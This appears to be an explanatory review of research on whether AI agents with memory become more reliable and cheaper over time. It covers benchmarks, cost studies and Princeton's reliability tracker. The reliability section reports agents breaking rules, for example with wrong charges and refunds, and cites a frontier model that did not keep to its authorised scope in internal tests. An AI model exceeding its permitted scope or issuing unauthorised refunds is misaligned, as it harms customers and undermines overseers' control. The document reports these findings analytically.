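The best system in the paper closed about a quarter of the gap between its stateless score and the maximum. ACE cost the most but ranked tenth by gain. Gemini 3 Flash with full context gained almost twice as much as ACE at about an eighth of the price.

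The leaderboard kept by Asawa and colleagues differs from the paper in several places. The two leading systems are now tied, and GPT-5.4's gain with a notepad has doubled. The leaderboard still covers only the twelve systems in the paper.

The paper concludes that simply keeping the full conversation in context beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for ACE, but much less clearly for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full context had practically the same gain and cost in the paper, and Mem0 is ahead on the leaderboard. The margins of error are also wide. The top system gained 25.4 ± 3.6 points, and Claude Code gained 23.9 ± 5.7. These margins come from the spread of the stateful runs, so they leave out any noise in the single stateless run.

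The design of the tasks may also favour full context. In sales forecasting, the agent gets one shop's sales for the past year and has to predict demand in three cities. Older data disappears from the company's warehouse, but a stateful agent can keep its own copies. A notepad raised Sonnet 4.6's average accuracy from 0.36 to 0.84, one of the clearest improvements in quality in the benchmark. Part of that improvement probably comes from having more data to fit rather than from learning how to forecast. Likewise, an agent with no record of earlier radio scans cannot report a channel that is silent today.

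### How accumulated state goes wrong

Some agents overreact to the latest result. In one sales run that Asawa and colleagues describe, the agent scored 0.945 and decided it had overpredicted New York's demand for certain products, including a king-size bed frame. It flattened its forecast for the bed to about 228 a year for the next five years. The score then slipped to 0.936, and the agent decided it had underpredicted demand for the same bed. Its next forecast rose from 321 to 580, or about 16% a year. The two scores barely differed, and each summarised 75 separate predictions, so neither was good evidence about demand for beds in New York. The agent still gave the latest score more weight than several years of earlier evidence about New York's long-run demand.

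Other agents have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. In the disease task, agents estimate survival for 36 patient groups after each study, although no single study measures all the traits that define the groups. By the fifteenth study, one agent had seen family history, cognitive scores and a protein marker in earlier data. The new study didn't include them, so the agent dismissed 28 of the groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate. Its reward was 0.005, about the same as for predicting a flat average.

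Agents also commonly make the opposite mistake of forming a wrong belief early and keeping it even after the environment marks their answers as wrong. Misleading experience can hurt performance considerably. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 in the notepad setup won about 2.6 big blinds per hand without state, but less than 1 with its notes (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets). The same model with full context gained slightly from experience, so poker experience itself did not cause the drop.

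Asawa and colleagues also split the normalized gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change, when the agent can use only its older knowledge. Plasticity is the gain on all the other problems, after the agent has some experience of the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad showed the most stability. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full context, showed almost none. But stability figures are small partly because the measure weights each part by its share of the problems. On the database task, only two of the 40 questions count towards stability, and the agent meets one of those before it has learned anything.

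### Newer models on the database task

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats memory as a prediction problem, since Claude has to decide what to keep before it knows what comes next. In November 2026 Anthropic tested newer models on CL-Bench's database questions. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

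Both models therefore have a normalized gain of about 53%, higher than any system achieved on this task in the June paper. Their raw gains of 0.18 and 0.19 are about half of Claude Code's 0.346 because the new models start from a much higher baseline. Without memory, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did with memory. The comparison is rough because the two tests may differ in harness and memory tools, but it suggests that a better model helped at least as much as stored experience on this task.

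These scores combine accuracy and efficiency, so they don't show whether memory reduced errors. Asawa and colleagues define the reward for a correct answer as 1 minus the share of the 15-query budget that the agent used, and a wrong answer earns 0. If Anthropic kept this rule, Opus 5.5 could have answered every question correctly both with and without memory, and cut its queries from about 5.2 to 2.4 per question. It could also have used the same number of queries on its correct answers in both cases and raised its accuracy from 78% to 100%. The scores establish only that at least 83.8% of the answers were correct with memory and at least 65.5% without, and those ranges overlap.

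The June paper offers weak evidence that memory prevented failures on this task, at least for an older model. Without state, Sonnet 4.6 often received a reward of zero on individual questions because it answered wrongly, timed out or ran over budget. With state, its average reward stayed above a certain level.

The models' notes also changed from one generation to the next. According to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), Sonnet 4.6 recorded only untested guesses. Opus 5 was the first to turn a wrong answer into a checked rule, and its files also held past answers and warnings about traps in the data.

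### Puzzles that return in a new form

Each question appears only once in CL-Bench. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests whether an agent remembers a method when it meets the same kind of problem again with different details. It uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the agent sees an input grid and has to produce the output grid by applying a hidden rule. The agent can request up to eight demonstrations of the rule and submit up to eight wrong answers, each of which adds one penalty point. If it fails altogether, it receives the full 16 points.

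Over 200 rounds, 25 puzzles each appear eight times, with long gaps and a new input every time, so a stored answer is useless but a stored rule is enough. The researchers then freeze the agent's memory and give it 100 new inputs for puzzles it has met and 100 puzzles it has never seen. They compare its spending with that of the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

share saved = (U_reset − U) / U_reset

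U is the average share of the 16-point budget used. An agent would score 1 if it solved everything without using any of the budget, and about 0 if its memory made no difference.

| What the agent keeps | Qwen3.5-9B, known puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B, new puzzles | GLM-5.3 Flash, known puzzles | GLM-5.3 Flash, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own notes, in a standard harness | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
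| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Past demonstrations, replayed automatically | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| A checked program for each puzzle | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Changes to its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

Replaying old demonstrations saved more than either model's own notes did, even though it takes no learning. This was partly because the harness, prime-agent, displayed only six stored entries and selected them before the next puzzle was known. GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the right rule was displayed on only 40 of the 154 returns for which it was available.

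The researchers also ran a third model, GPT-6 Luna, in three harnesses, and each failed differently. In prime-agent, an entry survived into later sessions only if the agent saved it as "global", which Luna never did. In hermes-agent, the stored skills loaded every time but contained only general advice. In openclaw, no memory reached permanent storage. Instructing Luna to save anything potentially useful clearly improved results only in prime-agent, where the share saved on known puzzles rose to 0.42.

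Specific instructions worked much better. The researchers told the agents to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. Luna then saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three harnesses. So the harnesses could store useful lessons and the agents could use them, but someone had to tell the agents what a useful lesson looked like. Some of prime-agent's built-in Python skills did not load during the tests, which may have hurt its results.

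GLM solved nearly every puzzle in the stream even with its memory wiped, so a better memory could add few successes. It mostly let GLM solve puzzles with fewer demonstrations and fewer wrong guesses.

### Transfer to new puzzles

No form of notes or programs produced a measurable saving on puzzles the agents hadn't seen before, even though the puzzles' rules draw on the same basic operations, which an agent could in principle have stored and recombined. *ArcMemo* (2025) stored separate concepts in this way and raised its ARC-AGI-1 score from 55.17 to 59.33. Transfer through notes is therefore possible, but the effect was small even in a system designed for it.

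An agent may also carry over an idea without reusing anything it stored. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows an agent that keeps notes and scripts while playing a newer, interactive set of ARC games. When the agent moved to a new task, it threw away the script it had used to establish a rule and wrote the rule out again, separating what was generally true from what applied only to the old task.

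Training the weights gave much better transfer. Lenton and colleagues had Qwen play while GLM, a stronger model with expert instructions, generated the action it would have taken in each situation. They then trained a small set of added weights so that Qwen would imitate GLM. After training, Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 before.

Some of that rise came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 31 of the new puzzles in a plain loop but only 18 inside prime-agent, so the harness lowered its score. With the expert instructions, it solved between 22 and 33. The trained model did better than untrained Qwen did either in the plain loop or with the instructions, which suggests that it had also learned something about the puzzles. It needed a stronger teacher, as in SkillRL, and the researchers' attempts to train Qwen without one failed. Most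 of their experiments used fairly small models on the easiest of the three ARC sets.

### Skills written by people and by models

Expert instructions made such a difference in Continual-ARC that the quality of what goes into memory looks at least as important as having a memory. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 87 professional tasks in fields from finance to cybersecurity. Each task comes with skills written by people, which contain instructions and sometimes scripts or examples. The skills have to cover a class of problems, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a particular answer. An automatic test passes or fails each attempt.

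Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more about the fields where skills helped least. Skills would probably help less on a randomly chosen task than these averages suggest, because the researchers excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

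They also asked three of the agents to write their own skills before starting a task. All three did worse than with no skills at all:

| Agent | Gain from human-written skills | Gain from self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

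The records of these runs show three causes. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skills were wrong but written with confidence.

The agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no trajectory to learn from and no result to check against. The experiment shows that a model cannot be relied on to write a helpful procedure in advance, but it is not evidence against learning from experience. Any advantage ReasoningBank or ACE has must come from what happened during earlier tasks.

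Self-written skills did less harm in an earlier edition of SkillsBench, where they lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points across seven setups, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. Both the agents and the tasks have changed since then, so the difference does not show that models have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the current set shares 79 tasks with one earlier version, which had 86, and that some of the shared tasks have new instructions or skills.

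Human-written skills also lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks in the earlier edition, by as much as 39.3 points. *SoK* links the largest drops to tasks the model already did well, where the skills introduced conflicting advice. An agent that loads a generally useful skill library may therefore do better on average but fail some tasks it used to complete.

SkillsBench also makes retrieval easier than it would be in practice, since each task comes with relevant skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents under harder conditions, up to searching a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially as agents had to do more of the selection themselves, even when the right skills were available.

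### When success rises

Stored experience helps most reliably when something specific recurs. In CL-Bench, all twelve systems gained on the spectrum, database and sales tasks, where an agent can directly reuse a channel, a column name or a growth rate. In poker, software repair and the disease studies, 16 of the 36 measured gains were negative, although many of the 36 were small enough to be noise. Those tasks also share a structure, but the agent has to recognise which part applies. The divide is sharper in Continual-ARC, where a saved program can almost eliminate the work of solving a familiar puzzle but doesn't help with a new one.

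The agent also needs feedback that identifies what it got right. The disease task gives no scores between studies, and only five of the twelve systems gained from experience there. A score alone isn't enough, though. A poker player learns the result of every hand, but luck can reward a bad decision, and the furniture forecaster misread a score that covered 75 predictions at once. The program library in Continual-ARC worked so well because the agent could test each program against known examples before saving it, which isn't possible in many jobs outside software.

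Finally, the model has to be capable enough to write a good lesson and to use it. Given the same expert guidance, GLM saved 0.74 on known puzzles and Qwen only 0.03. Qwen also gained little from GLM's notes until both models had the guidance, when it saved 0.34. Luna's results show that a capable model does not necessarily store the right things unprompted, but rigid rules about what to store can backfire. A1.ro's *Anthropic dezvăluie că inteligența artificială Claude poate „visa”* reports that when Anthropic told its models to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost much of the benefit of memory, while the older Sonnet 4.6 lost less. That rule made the models discard everything they had learned from correct answers, whereas the guidance that helped in Continual-ARC gave agents a way to check a lesson before saving it.

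## Whether later tasks become cheaper

Experience can save an agent work even when it helps the agent solve few additional tasks. With good notes, GLM-5.3 Flash solved familiar ARC puzzles using fewer demonstrations, and memory may also have saved work on database queries in CL-Bench. But writing notes, organizing them, and rereading them on every task also cost money. Later tasks become cheaper only if the savings exceed those costs.

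### Compound engineering

The best-known form of the claim comes from Every, a publisher that also makes software and calls its method compound engineering. Software usually gets harder to change as it grows, because each new feature has to fit in with all the old ones. The method is meant to reverse this by repeating four steps:

1. Plan: agents study the existing code and outside sources, then write a detailed plan.
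2. Work: an agent writes the code and tests it.
3. Review: specialised agents look for problems such as security holes, and the engineer decides what to fix.
4. Compound: agents write down what they learned, in a place where later plans can draw on it.

Every's plugin for coding agents puts general rules and preferences in CLAUDE.md, worked solutions in a folder called docs/solutions, plans in docs/plans and review findings in todos. The compound step alone starts six agents, including one that extracts the solution and another that works out how to prevent the problem from recurring. A single command that runs the whole process, from an idea to code ready for approval, uses more than 50 agents.

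Every advises engineers to spend 80% of the time they put into each feature on planning and review. It also advises them to spend half of their total working time improving the system, for example by building review agents and test generators. It says traditional teams spend about 90% of their time on features and 10% on everything else. A team that cuts its feature time from 90% to 50% has to build each feature in 44% less time to maintain its output.

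Most of the figures Every gives for the return on this investment are its own estimates. It says that an hour spent creating a review agent saves ten hours of review over the next year, and that one developer can now do the work of five from a few years ago, "based on our experience". Its promise of five to ten times faster iteration is for turning off Claude Code's permission prompts, which has nothing to do with learning. The frustration detector's improvement was measured, but in success rather than cost. Every also promises "exponential dividends" from giving agents more context, but shows no data. Its review agent example describes a fixed saving of ten hours a year, which would be an excellent return but isn't exponential.

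Kieran Klaassen, who runs Every's email assistant, adds steps to the loop in *Compound Engineering Gets an Upgrade* (2026) for choosing ideas at the start and polishing the product at the end. He now focuses mostly on these steps because the agent usually does the work in between correctly. He also says the models became more capable over the same period. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the accumulated notes without a comparison to an otherwise identical agent that keeps nothing between tasks.

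In *Learning from Every's Compound Engineering*, Will Larson describes introducing the method at the company Imprint. He used to ask his agent to update its instructions whenever he noticed a problem, and the compound step made this largely automatic. Setup took about an hour. Larson calls it a "cheap, useful experiment" and expects coding tools to absorb the practice within months. He gives no figures for any savings or for the cost of running the extra agents.

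### The full cost of a task

A fair comparison has to include everything that learning adds:

full cost = execution + writing lessons + retrieving lessons + maintaining lessons + (error rate × cost of repairing an error)

Execution cost covers tokens, tool charges and any time a person spends supervising. Retrieval cost includes reading stored lessons, which an agent may do again at every step. Because the cost of writing a lesson comes before the savings, each term should be an average over a long series of tasks, with any setup cost spread across them.

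Suppose learning reduces the execution cost from $1.00 to $0.80 per task, and the three memory terms together cost $0.15. Also suppose the agent makes an error on 5% of tasks, and each error costs $10 to repair.

| | Stateless | Stateful, same error rate | Stateful, 6% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Memory | – | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Repair | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
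| Full cost | $1.50 | $1.45 | $1.55 |

If the error rate stays at 5%, memory saves $0.05 per task. A rise to 5.5% would cancel that saving, a rise to 6% would turn it into a $0.05 loss, and a fall to 4% would triple it. If each error cost $100 to repair, a change of one percentage point would change the cost per task by $1, as much as the whole cost of execution without memory. When mistakes are expensive, learning therefore affects total cost more through reliability than through token savings.

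Published cost studies usually leave out the cost of repairing failed tasks. *PANDO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a web agent that learns skills as it works, divides the cost per task into execution, checking, learning during the tasks, and a share of any learning done beforehand. The paper notes that published results often omit at least one of these. Its own formula leaves out repair, since it counts only what the agent spent on a failed task.

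### What the learning costs

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that agents used for learning as well as for doing tasks. They use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) broadly, to mean any method by which an agent updates itself from experience. They compared five such methods with an agent that did not learn. The tasks were 105 software changes, in seven chains of 15 related tasks, and 89 varied command-line tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna each did every task once with each method.

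The simplest method keeps one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model looks at any recent failures and revises the note without testing the new version. The averages below cover both models and both sets of tasks.

| Method | What it updates | Success rate, compared with no learning | Total tokens, compared with no learning | Share of learning tokens spent on updates that no later task used |
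|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | One page of advice | +4.7 points | +4% | 0% |
| ReasoningBank | Stored lessons | −0.9 points | +7% | 64% |
| Meta-Harness | The harness's code | +2.6 points | 3.2 times as many | 53% |
| RRSI | The harness's code | +0.5 points | 3.6 times as many | 24% |
| EvoSkill | A set of skills | +0.9 points | 3.8 times as many | 38% |

Meta-Harness, RRSI and EvoSkill all used more tokens for learning than for doing the tasks. They test proposed changes by rerunning old tasks, and this testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the tokens they used for learning. On the command-line tasks, EvoSkill with DeepSeek used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

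Counting only execution tokens can make a method look more efficient than it is. On the same tasks, Meta-Harness with DeepSeek used 184 million tokens for execution, compared with 214 million for the short-note method. But it used another 578 million for learning, which made its total more than three times that of the short-note method. A longer series of tasks would give a good update more chances to save as many tokens as it took to learn, though these methods also keep using tokens for learning throughout the series.

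Maintaining the short note took few tokens, but the note still raised total token use in three of the four comparisons. The number of tokens per solved task is a better measure of its value. The note lowered this number on the software tasks by 9% with DeepSeek and 19% with Luna, and raised it on the command-line tasks by 2% and 7%. This fits the idea that lessons reduce tokens per solved task when tasks are related, but the differences are small and each task was run only once. Across all four comparisons, the note added 18 successes in 388 attempts.

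ReasoningBank reported that its memory method reduced the number of steps per task. In all four comparisons here, agents with memory used slightly more tokens to execute tasks than agents without it, even before counting the tokens used to judge runs and write lessons. These comparisons used different models and benchmarks from the original paper, but fewer steps don't guarantee a lower cost, because the agent may read more text at each step.

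Memory systems that answer questions about past conversations can also use far more tokens to maintain their memory than to answer questions. In *Memory Tax* (2026), a system called Memory-R2 used 34.0 million tokens to build its memory, 65.1 million to maintain it and only 2.3 million to answer questions. Retrieving passages directly from the stored material took 7.7 million tokens to answer questions and none to build or maintain a memory, and it got more answers right (25.8% compared with 21.3%). *MedMemoryBench* (2026) likewise found that most methods used most of their tokens to build the memory, and that several methods with high token use did not perform correspondingly better.

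Whether memory saves money also depends on what the agent would do without it. If the agent would otherwise reread its entire history, a compact memory eventually becomes cheaper. In a 400-turn conversation tested in *Total Recall at What Cost?* (2026), one system was cheaper immediately, Mem0 after 82 turns and a third system after 356. Under other conditions, the third system never became cheaper within 400 turns. If the agent would otherwise keep nothing, memory is harder to justify on cost. Every memory agent tested in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) used more tokens than the same model without memory.

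Vendors' comparisons need particular care. *Evaluating Memanto on DolphinBench for AI Agents* (2026) claims an agent cost of $2.17 for the memory product Memanto, compared with $57.99 to $96.56 in earlier runs with other memory systems. The Memanto run also used a different model, less reasoning effort and at most 6 steps per conversation instead of 60, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the product. According to the earlier runs' records, their 600 tests cost only $3.23 to $8.05, and most of the remaining money was spent on having the agent process the conversation histories beforehand.

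### Instruction files and the cost of execution

Stored advice can also make tasks more expensive to run, because agents act on what they read. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with instruction files for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain such a file.

The researchers tested four agent-model combinations with and without these files. They used 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks from repositories that had no such files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had added one.

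| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Written by a model | New tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4 points | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but all the increases in cost were. For example, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 cost $1.30 per SWE-bench task without a file and $1.51 with a model-written one. It also solved slightly fewer tasks with the file, so the cost per success rose from $2.17 to $2.57. The paper's text gives 19% as the maximum increase for developers' files, but its dollar figures show that 19% is the average and that the increase for GPT-5.2 was 42%.

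The agents cost more because they followed the instructions. They ran more tests, searched more files and used the tools the instructions mentioned. When the researchers removed the advice on testing from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. Descriptions of the codebase, which are common in these files, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

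Much of the advice also repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. When the researchers removed all other documentation from the repositories, the model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average. An instruction file therefore seems most useful when it contains something the agent couldn't easily find out for itself.

An earlier study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), reached a more favourable result. With an AGENTS.md file, the median completion time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the average number of output tokens fell by 20%. But most tokens were input, and average input fell by only about 10%, while median input hardly changed. The reduction in output seems to have come mainly from a small number of runs that used very many tokens.

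Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to explain the conflict by testing Claude Code and Codex with and without context files on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. The files did not measurably change either agent's success rate, and Codex's time and output changed by no more than 4%. In a repository called opshin, though, Claude Code finished about 24% sooner with the file, which warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task with the file and 3.7 times without it. The result covers only five tasks, and Khatri calls it exploratory, but the mechanism makes sense, because a one-sentence warning can save a lot of time if it stops an agent from repeating a slow step.

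These studies test fixed files, which may contain nothing learned from earlier tasks. They are evidence about the cost of reading and following stored advice, but don't rule out larger savings from lessons the agent learns from its own experience.

### Savings over a series of tasks

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that an agent cost less to run when it saved useful procedures in a directory while working through a series of business-software tasks. On ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage internal requests, the agent with saved procedures cost $0.44 per task, 43.7% less than the same agent starting afresh each time, which implies a baseline of about $0.78. Its success rate was also 3.4 percentage points higher.

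Without its directory, the agent would have had to keep working out how to use the platform's programming interface. Checking the directory took only one or two calls, and the agent added an entry only when it learned something new, so upkeep took little work. The directory grew quickly during the first third of the tasks and then levelled off, because most types of task had already come up. The experiment used one model and one order of tasks, and another order might have produced a different saving.

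Token use in other systems also falls early on and then levels off. *GenericAgent* (2026) had its agent do each task three times. The first run used far more tokens than the second and third, which used similarly few. In *Experience as a Compass* (2026), token use on a set of research questions rose at first while the system explored, then fell and levelled off.

*Use and Disuse* (2026) reports that a memory system called Hippocam cost about 10% less per task in the later part of its runs, with higher accuracy, but the later tasks may have been easier. Token counts are an imperfect measure of cost because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. On one benchmark in the paper, Hippocam read 232,500 input tokens per task and a rival read 65,000, but only 30,400 of Hippocam's tokens were uncached, compared with 52,700 of the rival's.

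### Which curve the savings follow

A plateau is one way for savings to run out. They can also continue but take more and more experience to obtain. Manufacturers have long used a learning curve in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. With a fall of 20% per doubling, the cost of task n is

cost of task n = cost of task 1 × n^(log₂ 0.8) ≈ cost of task 1 × n^(−0.32)

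Task 1,000 then costs about 11% of the first. Saving another 20% takes 1,000 more tasks, and the next 20% takes 2,000 more.

Compounding in the strict sense would mean that cost falls by a fixed percentage with every task:

cost of task n = cost of task 1 × (1 − r)^(n−1)

With r at about 0.22%, this curve also reaches 11% at task 1,000, but it behaves very differently before and after that point.

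| Task | 20% fall per doubling | 0.22% fall per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 48% | 98% |
| 100 | 23% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 8.7% | 1.2% |

If the savings compound, the cost per task keeps falling by the same percentage with each task, even after hundreds of tasks. A steep drop over the first few dozen tasks may feel like compounding to a user, but it isn't evidence of it, because the learning curve also falls much faster at the start. No real agent could sustain compounding forever, because it still has to read each request and do the work.

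PANDO's results offer a rough test of the two curves. The agent did 910 web tasks in a fixed order and saved rules and routines along the way. Li and colleagues report that the cost per task fell from $0.164 at the first task to $0.062 at the last, for a total of $77.4. A learning curve through those endpoints, with cost falling about 9% each time the number of completed tasks doubles, would give a total of about $66. A fixed percentage fall per task would give about $95. The actual total is somewhat closer to the learning curve's. It would also fit a cost that levels off at around $0.062, with the excess above that level halving about every 140 tasks. Two endpoints and a total aren't enough to determine the curve's shape, but they don't support a fixed percentage fall per task.

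The size of PANDO's saving is uncertain because the researchers compare its total cost with $149.2, which is 910 times the cost of the first task. That assumes that with a stateless agent, every task would have cost as much as the first, although some tasks are easier than others. In a separate test on 300 tasks, the learned rules and routines produced most of the improvement in success, while routing, image compression and prompts designed for caching produced most of the token savings. An agent could in principle use some of those techniques without learning anything.

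Random variation in cost makes the curves harder to tell apart. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that an agent's most expensive run on a coding problem typically cost twice as much as its cheapest run on the same problem. With that much variation, researchers can easily miss a gradual fall of 9% per doubling unless they repeat the whole series in different orders, alongside an otherwise identical agent that retains nothing between tasks.

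## How reliability has moved as models grew more capable

The models behind agents keep improving. If a stronger model by itself makes an agent more reliable, a team that upgrades its model while collecting notes could easily credit the notes for the improvement. Tests of agents that keep nothing between tasks show how much reliability comes from capability alone.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded severity. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

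The group used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. From τ-bench the group took 26 airline customer-service tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. For each model, the researchers:

- ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it
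- reworded each task in five ways
- made tools fail with a probability of 20%
- changed the names and data formats that the tools used
- asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task
- had a model look for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and rate how serious they were

Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. They report severity separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

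Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The averages below come from the tracker's November 2026 leaderboard, with the 15 agents grouped by accuracy.

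| Agents | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four most accurate | 78% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Middle eight | 55% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Three least accurate | 24% | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so random confidence ratings would score 0.5. Prompt robustness is accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the original wording, and compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent broke no rules.

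Rewording a request hurts strong agents about as much as weak ones. Tool failures hurt most agents very little, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive because a broken tool, unlike a paraphrase, is a real obstacle.

Calibration has clearly improved, but perhaps because accuracy rose rather than because agents know more about their own limits. An agent that claimed to be 90% sure of every answer would have calibration scores of 0.34, 0.65 and 0.88 at the accuracies of the three groups, from least to most accurate. The real scores are close, at 0.45, 0.73 and 0.85. Higher accuracy alone is less likely to improve discrimination. The most accurate agent, at 80.0% accuracy, scores only 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which of its answers to check.

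Compliance has also improved with capability. But when stronger agents do break a rule, the damage isn't reliably smaller, and for nine of the 15 agents the average violation was rated worse than "medium". Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. Frontier models still have trouble staying within bounds. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

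Whether reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how one compares the two scales. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and the overall reliability score correlate at about 0.92. Reliability rises from 0.69 for the least accurate agent to 0.85 for the most accurate. That looks small beside the increase in accuracy from 17% to 80%, but it closes about half the distance to a perfect score. About four fifths of the rise in reliability comes from predictability, which improves almost automatically with accuracy. The other two components, consistency and robustness, hardly differ between these two agents.

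### What the consistency scores mean

Outcome consistency is lowest in the middle group of agents. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, so the least accurate agent, at 16.7% accuracy, scores 0.80 for consistency, close to the best agents. Rabanser and colleagues also find that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but a small model can also score high by failing the same tasks every time.

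The outcomes of five runs of a task can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which give consistency scores of 1, 0.36 and 0.04. An average of 0.84 therefore means that between 17% and 25% of tasks had mixed outcomes. For the middle group's average of 0.68, the range is 33% to 50%.

Using only five runs also biases these scores upwards. If an agent's true outcome consistency is C, its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8C. Correcting for this lowers 0.84 to 0.80 and 0.68 to 0.60. The agents' ranking stays the same, but the gap between them grows.

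Someone deploying an agent may care more about a different number: the chance that it succeeds again on a task it has just done correctly. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task, then the chance that it succeeds once and fails the next time is p(1 − p), which averages (1 − C)/4 over all tasks. Dividing by the success rate m gives

chance that a success repeats = 1 − (1 − C) / 4m

After the correction for five runs, the tracker's figures put the chance that an agent repeats a success at 63% to 66% for the three least accurate agents, 72% to 87% for the middle eight and 93% to 95% for the top four. By this measure, reliability has followed capability quite closely. Part of the rise is unavoidable, since an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks repeats at least 80% of its successes on average. The best agents exceed the minimum set by their own success rates, but they still fail on the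 next attempt after about one success in 16.

Agents vary in how they work as well as in their results. On repeated runs they choose similar kinds of action, with similarity scores of 0.77 to 0.90, but the order of the actions varies more, with scores of 0.58 to 0.78. The time and money they use on the same task typically vary by 21% to 39% of the average. Neither kind of variation has an obvious link to accuracy. The agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 80.0% have almost the same overall consistency scores, 0.76 and 0.77.

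### How far to trust the method

The study uses only one harness for each of its two benchmarks, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that another harness could give quite different results. On τ-bench, if a single task goes from five matching outcomes to a 3–2 split, outcome consistency falls by almost 0.04, a large drop compared with many of the differences between models.

The temperature setting makes comparisons over time harder. Setting it to zero removes most of the deliberate randomness in a model's choices, leaving variation from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. A deployed agent may use a higher temperature and vary more. Users can't change the temperature on reasoning models, so these ran at the provider's default. This may have made the test harder for reasoning models, but they were still generally more reliable than the others.

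The group has also corrected its formula for outcome consistency. An earlier version gave zero to any task with mixed results, so it measured only the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Scores from that version are too low to compare with current ones.

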